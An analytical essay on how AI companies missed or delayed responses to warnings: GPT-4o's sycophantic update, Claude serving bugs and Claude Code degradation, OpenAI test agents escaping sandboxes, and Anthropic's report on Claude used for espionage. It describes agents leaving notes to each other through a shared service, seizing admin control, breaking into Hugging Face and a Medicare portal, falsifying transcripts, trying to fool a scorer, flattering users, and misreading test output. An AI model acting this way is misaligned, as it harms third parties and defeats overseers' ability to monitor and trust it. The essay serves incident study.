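On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

OpenAI had run offline evaluations of the update, in which the model answered fixed sets of questions, some on subjects such as mathematics and programming and others testing its personality. It had also given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Experienced staff had spent time talking to the model, which they called a "vibe check". The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but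 some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

Their report was vague. Some worried about tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of subjective remarks. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

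The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings, among other measures. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. The depth recorder at the Newport torpedo station had a similar weakness, since it shared the error it was supposed to detect.

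None of the offline evaluations OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, so good scores in mathematics had no bearing on what the testers had noticed. The testers' judgement was the only evidence based on the model's manner as a whole, but OpenAI let a larger amount of less relevant evidence outweigh it.

OpenAI could have delayed this update for a week, instead of rejecting it or giving it to everyone, while it asked the testers for examples of what bothered them and wrote a test to check. If it had rejected every update that a tester disliked, it would have released very few. But delaying a routine update would have done little harm, so even a modest chance that the testers were right would have justified the delay.

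OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had recognised a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to block releases based on qualitative reports, even when A/B tests look good.

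### Three bugs at Anthropic, August–September 2025

OpenAI's update had gone to everyone at once, but the faults that Anthropic introduced that summer affected only some users of its model Claude, and at different times. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes these faults. A postmortem is an organisation's published account of an incident it has investigated.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started mistakenly sending some ordinary requests to servers that the company was preparing for very long texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally misdirected many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

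A second bug, from 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely. An answer to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code might contain an obvious error. The third bug appeared when Anthropic deployed new code for choosing the next word, also in late August. The new code exposed an older fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The fault sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, but Anthropic removed the workaround because engineers thought they had solved the underlying problem.

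Three bugs were producing different symptoms on different systems, so the complaints contradicted one another. The first bug also affected users very unevenly, because once a wrong server had answered a user, it was likely to answer that user's next messages too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some of them got a run of bad answers, while others noticed nothing.

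Averages hide this kind of fault. Suppose Claude normally fails at 10% of tasks, and the wrong server doubles that to 20%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate rises only to 10.08%. By the usual statistical standards, engineers would need about 2.2 million tasks from before the change and as many from after it to detect the difference reliably. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server, the overall rate would be 11.6%, and about 5,900 tasks from each period would be enough. But a user who kept getting the wrong server would see twice as many failures as usual in either case, so their complaint could be accurate even if the company could not detect a change in its average.

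Anthropic's evaluations had other weaknesses. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that checked only its final answers could miss them. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, because tests run elsewhere can't detect customers' requests going to the wrong server. It also admitted relying too heavily on evaluations whose results varied a lot by chance. When complaints surged on 29 August, it did not immediately connect them with that day's change to the servers.

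Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These limits are good, but they often kept engineers from seeing the answers people were complaining about. Engineers could read the conversation if a user sent the complaint through the product, but not if the user only complained on social media.

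Engineers corrected the second bug on 2 September and the routing error on 4 September, although the routing correction did not reach every platform until 18 September. The compiler fault was harder to diagnose because the same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. They confirmed it on one model, Haiku 3.5, and withdrew the new code there on 4 September. They withdrew it from Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user reports of symptoms that matched.

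Anthropic never managed to reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code anyway. This was the right response to a clean test, because Anthropic knew the code could fail on another model, and a fault that disappeared when someone looked for it could easily have escaped the tests. The precaution also had little downside, since the more exact method of choosing words that Anthropic adopted on these chips was only slightly less efficient.

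### Claude Code, March–April 2026

By 2026 Claude Code was an AI agent that could read a project's files, edit them and run commands for half an hour or more without supervision. Anthropic's second postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three changes that made it worse:

1. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default "effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal tests had found medium effort only slightly less capable and much faster. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change.
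2. On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to do this once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it did so at every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had chosen its approach. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic corrected this on 10 April.
3. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. A broader set of tests then included one in which performance fell by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

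Two unrelated experiments at first kept staff from reproducing the memory bug. One, which ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the customer version. Like the AECL engineers who edited too slowly to trigger the Therac-25's fault, staff were testing under conditions that hid the bug. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

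Anthropic called sessions left idle for more than an hour a "corner case", but they were normal for some of the heaviest users. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. The US Army had similarly misjudged how long its crews left Patriot batteries running.

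### The analysis of an AMD user's logs

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic receives bug reports for Claude Code. The date comes from VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik did the data analysis behind the complaint. His report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which Claude wrote from his logs, covers 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April.

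The logs recorded what the agent had done, so they did not depend on anyone's memory or mood:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits code without reading it first is likely to break something, so these figures are good evidence for the symptom claim. They also count against habituation, which Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) offered as one possible explanation. Higher expectations might make users interrupt the agent more often, but would not directly make it read fewer files.

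The comparison had weaknesses. In early March Vanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, so some of the later decline may reflect different work or less careful supervision. But the number of files read per edit had already fallen from 5.2 in the week beginning 9 February to 2.8 the following week, before he added sessions. A less convincing measure came from a program Vanik wrote to catch phrases the agent used to avoid work, such as "good stopping point". It triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. Because he wrote it in response to the behaviour, the lack of earlier triggers means little unless he also ran it on the older logs.

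The report was less successful at explaining the decline. It attributed it mainly to a change in March, when Anthropic stopped showing users the model's reasoning, and said that this correlated "precisely" with the drop in quality. Vanik could still estimate the length of the reasoning, because each block carried a signature whose length closely tracked that of the text. By that estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late in the month and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after Anthropic had hidden all the reasoning. The model was therefore reasoning much less, but the drop came before Anthropic hid the reasoning, and hiding it made almost no difference to its length.

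The report also tested a popular theory that Claude was worse during American working hours, when demand was high. After 8 March, the estimated reasoning was shorter outside those hours. The report still concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning, because the highest hourly figure was 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times before 8 March. But the highest figure came from only 13 blocks of reasoning and the next highest from 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before.

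Some users also cited benchmark scores as proof of a decline. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tests and differed little where the tests overlapped. Aggregate figures can mislead people who believe a complaint as well as people who doubt it.

### Anthropic's public denials

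Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered Laurenzo's complaint on GitHub and on the forum Hacker News. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only what users saw. He pointed instead to two other changes, the lower default effort and "adaptive thinking", which let the model vary how long it reasoned at each step. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking on 9 February with a new model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic closed the complaint, and Cherny wrote that it looked like "a fairly clear default effort issue".

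A user in the discussion then supplied the IDs of five of his sessions. Cherny read the transcripts and found that every request had used high effort, so the default could not be the cause. The model had not reasoned at all in the steps where it invented facts, while the steps with extensive reasoning were correct. He now suspected adaptive thinking, gave users a setting to turn it off, and said his team was investigating. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the sessions was soon getting poor results again.

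Those five transcripts did more to correct Anthropic's diagnosis than many general complaints could have. They also showed that Anthropic had dismissed the complaint too early. Cherny had good reason to reject the claim about hidden reasoning, but that did not mean Claude Code was working properly.

Anthropic's other statements showed the same confusion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that a spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. A later article, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), says the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Even if every denial about the company's motives was true, it did not answer the users' main complaint that the product worked less well.

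In the postmortem, published on 23 April, Anthropic confirmed the symptoms but rejected the theory that it had weakened the model itself. It said that developers who used Claude directly through its programming interface had not been affected. Nearly all the evidence about causes comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

The postmortem also leaves part of the AMD analysis unexplained. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes Anthropic found, but the dates fit less well. Vanik's logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the word limit and only six days after the memory bug began. The lower default effort could explain some of the decline in March but none of the decline in February. Adaptive thinking and the new model arrived at about the right time, but the postmortem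 does not discuss either as a cause.

Anthropic's motives are also disputed. Many users suspected that a shortage of computing power was behind the changes, which the company denied. Reducing the default effort did save computing power, and Anthropic told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. But users had also complained about frozen screens, which gave the company another plausible reason to reduce effort. Users were right that Claude Code was reasoning less by default, but nobody has shown that a shortage was the reason.

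### How long the corrections took

| Case | First harmful change | First reports | Investigation | First correction | Last correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Before release, from testers | 26–27 April | 27 April | About 29 April |
| Claude, 2025 | 5 August 2025 | Early August | From late August | 2 September | 18 September |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 4 March 2026 | Early March | From early March | 7 April | 20 April |

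OpenAI could act within days because a single update had caused the problem and the previous version was available. In 2025 Anthropic received complaints for about three weeks before it opened an investigation, because it could not distinguish them from the usual variation. It then made its first correction within about a week.

In 2026 Anthropic began investigating almost at once but took 34 days to restore the default effort. This delay was harder to justify than the 15 days it took to correct the memory bug, because the change was already known. Anthropic could have restored high effort as a precaution while it studied the complaints, and let users who wanted faster answers choose medium. Responses would have been slow more often and customers would have used up their allowances faster, but the company accepted these drawbacks in April anyway.

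As with the Mark 14 torpedo, overlapping faults made complaints after a correction easy to misjudge. By 17 April, Anthropic had corrected the first two problems but had introduced the third the day before, so someone who said that day that Claude Code was still bad might have seemed impossible to satisfy. InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user found the word limit still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed the limit.

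### New complaints in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released another model, Claude Fable 5.1, and within a day some users said it was worse than the model it replaced. *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026), a post on the AI-critical blog The AI Downside, collected their comments from Hacker News, along with replies from people who disagreed. One complaint was that Anthropic had removed a useful display of the model's reasoning. Another was that a Claude Opus model had run software tests and searched the output for the word "PASS", missing the tests that had failed.

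Nobody has confirmed that the new model was worse overall, and opinions formed within a day of a release are weak evidence. The two specific complaints are easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a display is missing, and the session log would record what the agent searched for. The second complaint is more serious, because an agent that overlooks failed tests may report that its work succeeded. The user caught the mistake by looking at the output, but a Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that when agents run in an automated sequence, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream".

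## Early warnings about OpenAI's agents, May–September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The first people to notice a problem were OpenAI's own staff, not outside users as with Claude Code, and they saw agents misbehaving at least three times in the seven weeks before the break-in. Most of what is known about those warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

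The agents that broke in were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the internet and from the rest of the company, but they could still reach Artifactory, a shared service that supplied them with software packages.

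### An observation in late May

In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around that time an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and saw agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom the team told, or what anyone did in response.

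Some press accounts went further than OpenAI's own report. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, wrote that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were using a software flaw to get online. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, wrote that the company saw the escapes and let the evaluation run. But OpenAI's report states only that one team saw the forbidden access, not that it understood the flaw behind it, and gives 27 June as the date of the decision to let an evaluation continue. The people who could have stopped the tests may not have known what the team had seen.

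As a precaution, OpenAI could have cut the agents off from Artifactory in May until someone had read the notes. It could also have removed the login that all the agents shared and were using to post messages, as it did in July. Following up on the observation might also have revealed that agents doing unrelated research had used other people's Hugging Face accounts on 26 May.

The delay may also have made the problem worse. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and the notes earlier agents had left there. This appears to be the model that later did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they should not have touched,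 and that such probing became more common as training went on. Unlike the Mark 14 torpedo, whose faults stayed the same while the Navy waited, a model in training can learn more of the behaviour that someone has failed to report.

### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

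The Bureau of Ordnance and AECL had waited because they doubted the reports they received. OpenAI's responders had confirmed the behaviour and knew which test it came from, but they judged it tolerable. OpenAI does not give their reasons. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the responders may have seen a network scan as normal test behaviour that went slightly beyond the permitted limits.

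That would explain the scan but not the message board. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and had accepted the risk of running them without the usual safeguards because the sandboxes were supposed to contain them. Once responders knew that agents were communicating across sandboxes, they had evidence that containment was failing, whether or not anything had gone wrong yet.

The responders also seem to have missed the most serious development, which was that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI found the evidence only after an outage in July. Pausing the run would have given staff time to search Artifactory for that evidence. When OpenAI interrupted its cyber evaluations in July, it restarted them two days later. By the reasoning behind the action threshold, even a modest chance that the agents would get out was enough to justify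 a pause that short.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had brought a rebuilt version online, blocked the flaw they had found and reported it to the software's maker, JFrog. The cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

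More people now knew that something was wrong, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Responders had identified it eight days earlier. The observation in May, the alert in June and the outage all involved agents misusing the same service, but apparently nobody with the authority to stop the tests had connected them. The people who saw these warnings all worked for one company, whereas the Therac-25 machines were in different hospitals.

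Like AECL's new microswitches, the repair corrected only the fault that engineers had found, on the assumption that there was no other. Three attempts by agents to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, which could have made the repair look successful. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had started a new message board.

OpenAI could have blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes and cut off the agents' access to Artifactory until someone had explained the messages. This would have delayed research that needed outside software, but it would not have depended on finding every flaw. OpenAI took both steps on 20 July, after the break-in.

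### Two inquiries into one intrusion

The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials by "an autonomous AI agent system", but named no attacker. The company had replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and informed the police. It advised users to change their access tokens while it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

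Hugging Face could be confident about what had happened because it had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It was more careful about the cause. It did not know which model had driven the agents, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It did not consider that a developer might have lost control of its own test.

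On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison dates this contact to 16 July.) It did not yet suspect its own agents, but its staff had already seen agents go online without permission in May and found Artifactory compromised in July. A report of an intrusion by unidentified AI agents was therefore a good reason for OpenAI to search its own logs. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an unnamed attacker.

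An alert about its own systems eventually led OpenAI to the answer. On 19 July its monitoring tool detected unusual requests connected with Artifactory, and responders traced them to ExploitGym. At first they had no reason to connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

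Neither company alone could have confirmed the link. Hugging Face had records of what the intruder did on its machines, but not of who had started the agents or why. The server name pointed to OpenAI, but a criminal could have attacked from a hijacked OpenAI machine. OpenAI could tell that its agents had collected Hugging Face credentials, but not that these were used in the intrusion Hugging Face had announced.

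Even the matching credentials left some doubt, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them too. The storage account was stronger evidence, since an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use it. Together, the matching credentials, storage account and server name made two separate attacks very unlikely. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

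Hugging Face was nearly unable to analyse the attack. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not. OpenAI's alert of 19 July did not depend on Hugging Face's analysis, so OpenAI would probably have found the credentials anyway. But without Hugging Face's records, it would have had more trouble working out what the agents had done with them.

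### OpenAI's admission and its new rules

OpenAI conceded in August that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It has since expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. When this monitoring flags something serious, the system pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI aims to send notifications within 30 minutes. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the warning is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

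The rule shifts the burden of proof, and the night before the *Challenger* launch showed that this can matter a great deal. In June the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, someone would have had to show that the alert was false for the run to continue, and the responders had established that it was real. They might still have argued that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test, so the rule will work only if OpenAI stops staff from counting a real but familiar breach as a false alarm.

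The events of 19 July suggest what the time limit could prevent. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. If staff had received the alert within 30 minutes and paused the runs 30 minutes after that, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the secrets.

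OpenAI is also writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. Staff had seen both by the end of June. The company plans to specify who can pause a test and who can approve a restart, which should make a decision like the one on 7 July easier to question.

OpenAI also says in its report that it believes its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is harder to assess because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, which makes catching the same incident an easy test. A better test would be whether the monitoring detects different misbehaviour without constantly paging staff about harmless activity, but OpenAI has published no figures on this.

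### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

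Wijk and colleagues also disputed OpenAI's explanation of the intrusion, which was that the agents were looking for solutions to their test. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that the answers would pass as honest ones. The agents' aim affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not deter an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

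The two accounts also differ on whether agents altered records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, for example by making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records. Either way, a transcript that an agent can alter is not a reliable check on that agent.

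The review could not determine what OpenAI staff should have done in May and June. The earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the reviewers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it. The main source on the early warnings is therefore OpenAI, whose own conduct is in question.

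In the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported another warning, which two employees had emailed to top executives months before the attack. The employees were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed.

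The reporters saw messages setting out the employees' concerns, which are stronger evidence than a recollection after the event. The emails identified a weakness that mattered in July, though they did not predict an attack on another company. Outside security researchers told the same newspaper that OpenAI had at first ignored their reports of other flaws, including one that let them read employees' internal communications.

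### How many alerts were harmless?

The on-call staff on 27 June had to judge one alert without knowing what would follow, whereas a reader who knows about the break-in can easily pick out the three warnings that preceded it. To decide whether the staff's advice was reasonable, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI received and how many came to nothing. OpenAI's report, the independent review and the press accounts all omit these figures.

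Some reports suggest that escapes were not rare. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an OpenAI employee who told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. It also cites people who told Reuters that evaluations produced so much data that staff could not always keep up. A separate Decoder article reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. These reports cover known incidents and do not show how often an alert like the one in June led to serious harm.

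The share of such alerts that come before a serious break-in is missing, and it could change whether pausing the test is justified. If it were one in 100 and staff paused for two days each time, they would lose 200 days of testing for every break-in they prevented, which a developer might well accept. If it were one in 10,000, they would lose 20,000 days, and letting most runs continue would be easier to defend. A developer may also set its threshold for pausing too high, because the pause delays its own testing while another company suffers much of the damage from a break-in.

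The 27 June alert is best compared with other alerts in which agents were communicating across sandboxes, since responders had already established that this was happening. Harmless network-scan alerts without that feature are little evidence that this one was harmless. An earlier escape may also count as harmless only because nobody looked for its effects, much as a faulty aircraft part can pass a workshop test. Criticism of the decision to restart on 7 July is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over Artifactory.

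### The Australian Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, while researching public medical spending. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

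Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled on 23 November. The agent gained access on 19 June, Australian time, and someone at OpenAI had noted the access internally by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a government inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Officials saw the message about 36 hours later and validated it on 14 September. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

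The access therefore went unreported for about 12 weeks. OpenAI may not have known about it for the first 54 days, but the next 29 are harder to justify. OpenAI may have wanted to be sure before alarming a government, but it could have sent a provisional notice that said what it was still checking. The agency that ran the portal could then have searched its own records, which OpenAI could not do. In July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the day it found the credentials, before either company knew they were investigating the same intrusion.

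OpenAI also sent its notice to a public inbox, though it evidently had a better way to reach the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news aggregator's account, reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. The meeting does not prove that Altman withheld anything. He may not have known, since employees told Frenkel and colleagues that he was not closely involved in security.

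OpenAI apologised ahead of a parliamentary hearing on the breach, SBS News reported on 29 September in *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again and described new internal measures (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The company admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

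OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that whether to report was still their decision. On 10 November the government accepted every recommendation of a review it had ordered, including mandatory reporting. The police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

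## Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage, 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a hacking group had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies, and that the model had done most of the work. Outsiders had to decide whether to believe the company's report, just as Anthropic had to decide that year whether to believe users' complaints about Claude.

Outsiders could check very little of Anthropic's report, because only Anthropic holds the logs of what people ask Claude to do on its servers, and no victim of the 2025 campaign appears to have published its own records. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following year, the two companies could compare their records.

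### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), dates the discovery to mid-September. One of the company's monitoring systems had flagged suspicious activity, and staff then investigated for ten days. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, later testified to Congress under oath. He said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, according to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

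Anthropic banned accounts as staff identified them, without waiting to understand the whole operation. This was a sensible interim precaution because the company could restore an account it had banned by mistake, but the attackers could have used an account left open against another target.

Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful". It used Claude Code with widely available security-testing software. The operators posed as security testers and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

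Anthropic published its findings on 13 November and corrected its summary post the next day. The post had claimed that the attack reached thousands of requests per second. The corrected text reads "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", so the original had exaggerated the rate by a factor of hundreds or more. The error mattered because the full report, which gave the lower rate, treats the pace as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests a second is still too fast for a person typing, but it shows only that a program was sending them. Establishing whether Claude was making the decisions requires knowing what the requests and answers contained.

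### The missing evidence

| Claim | What the report gave | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers used Claude to attack organisations | An outline of six phases and two examples of who did what | Transcripts and the names of the tools |
| About 30 targets and a handful of successes | The types of organisation | Their names and the exact number of successes |
| Claude did 80–90% of the work | A statement that this came from the pace, number and pattern of requests | The data and the calculation |
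| The Chinese state sponsored the group | The conclusion | The grounds for it |

Security researchers objected most to the lack of indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of files that other organisations can look for in their own logs. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, who said the report contained no intelligence that defenders could act on. He added that it described only standard techniques that existing tools could detect. A specialist who writes as djnn complained that hardly any of the information was verifiable, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The Stack contrasted the report with one that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier. That report also described a suspected Chinese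 group using AI, but it included indicators.

Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. The only reason he gave for not releasing them to the public was that Anthropic had not wanted to share them. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

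Withholding indicators can be justified, because publishing them shows attackers which of their traces defenders can recognise, and some details might identify a victim. But these attackers already knew that Anthropic had caught them, because it had banned their accounts. And because the indicators were shared only privately, organisations without a sharing agreement could not search for the intruders or test the report.

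Beaumont suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being challenged. That is possible, but a company that prefers to share indicators privately would omit them from a true report as well as a false one, so the omission is weak evidence that the campaign never happened. Its main effect was to make outsiders rely on their trust in Anthropic. Anthropic could have reduced this problem by letting independent reviewers read the logs in confidence, as OpenAI did for part of its own investigation in 2026.

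### Anthropic's interests and record

Critics also pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. The researcher Daniel Card called the announcement "marketing guff". A report that state-sponsored spies chose Claude makes the model look capable, and this one also advised security teams to defend themselves with AI, which Anthropic sells. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models, so it had an interest too.

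Anthropic also admitted in the report that hackers had got past its safeguards and that Claude had made up results, both of which it had reason to hide. A company inventing a story to promote its product would be unlikely to include these details, so the report is probably not an outright invention. The details are weaker evidence against exaggeration, because a company can honestly report a real event and still overstate it, as some airmen and submarine captains did in wartime.

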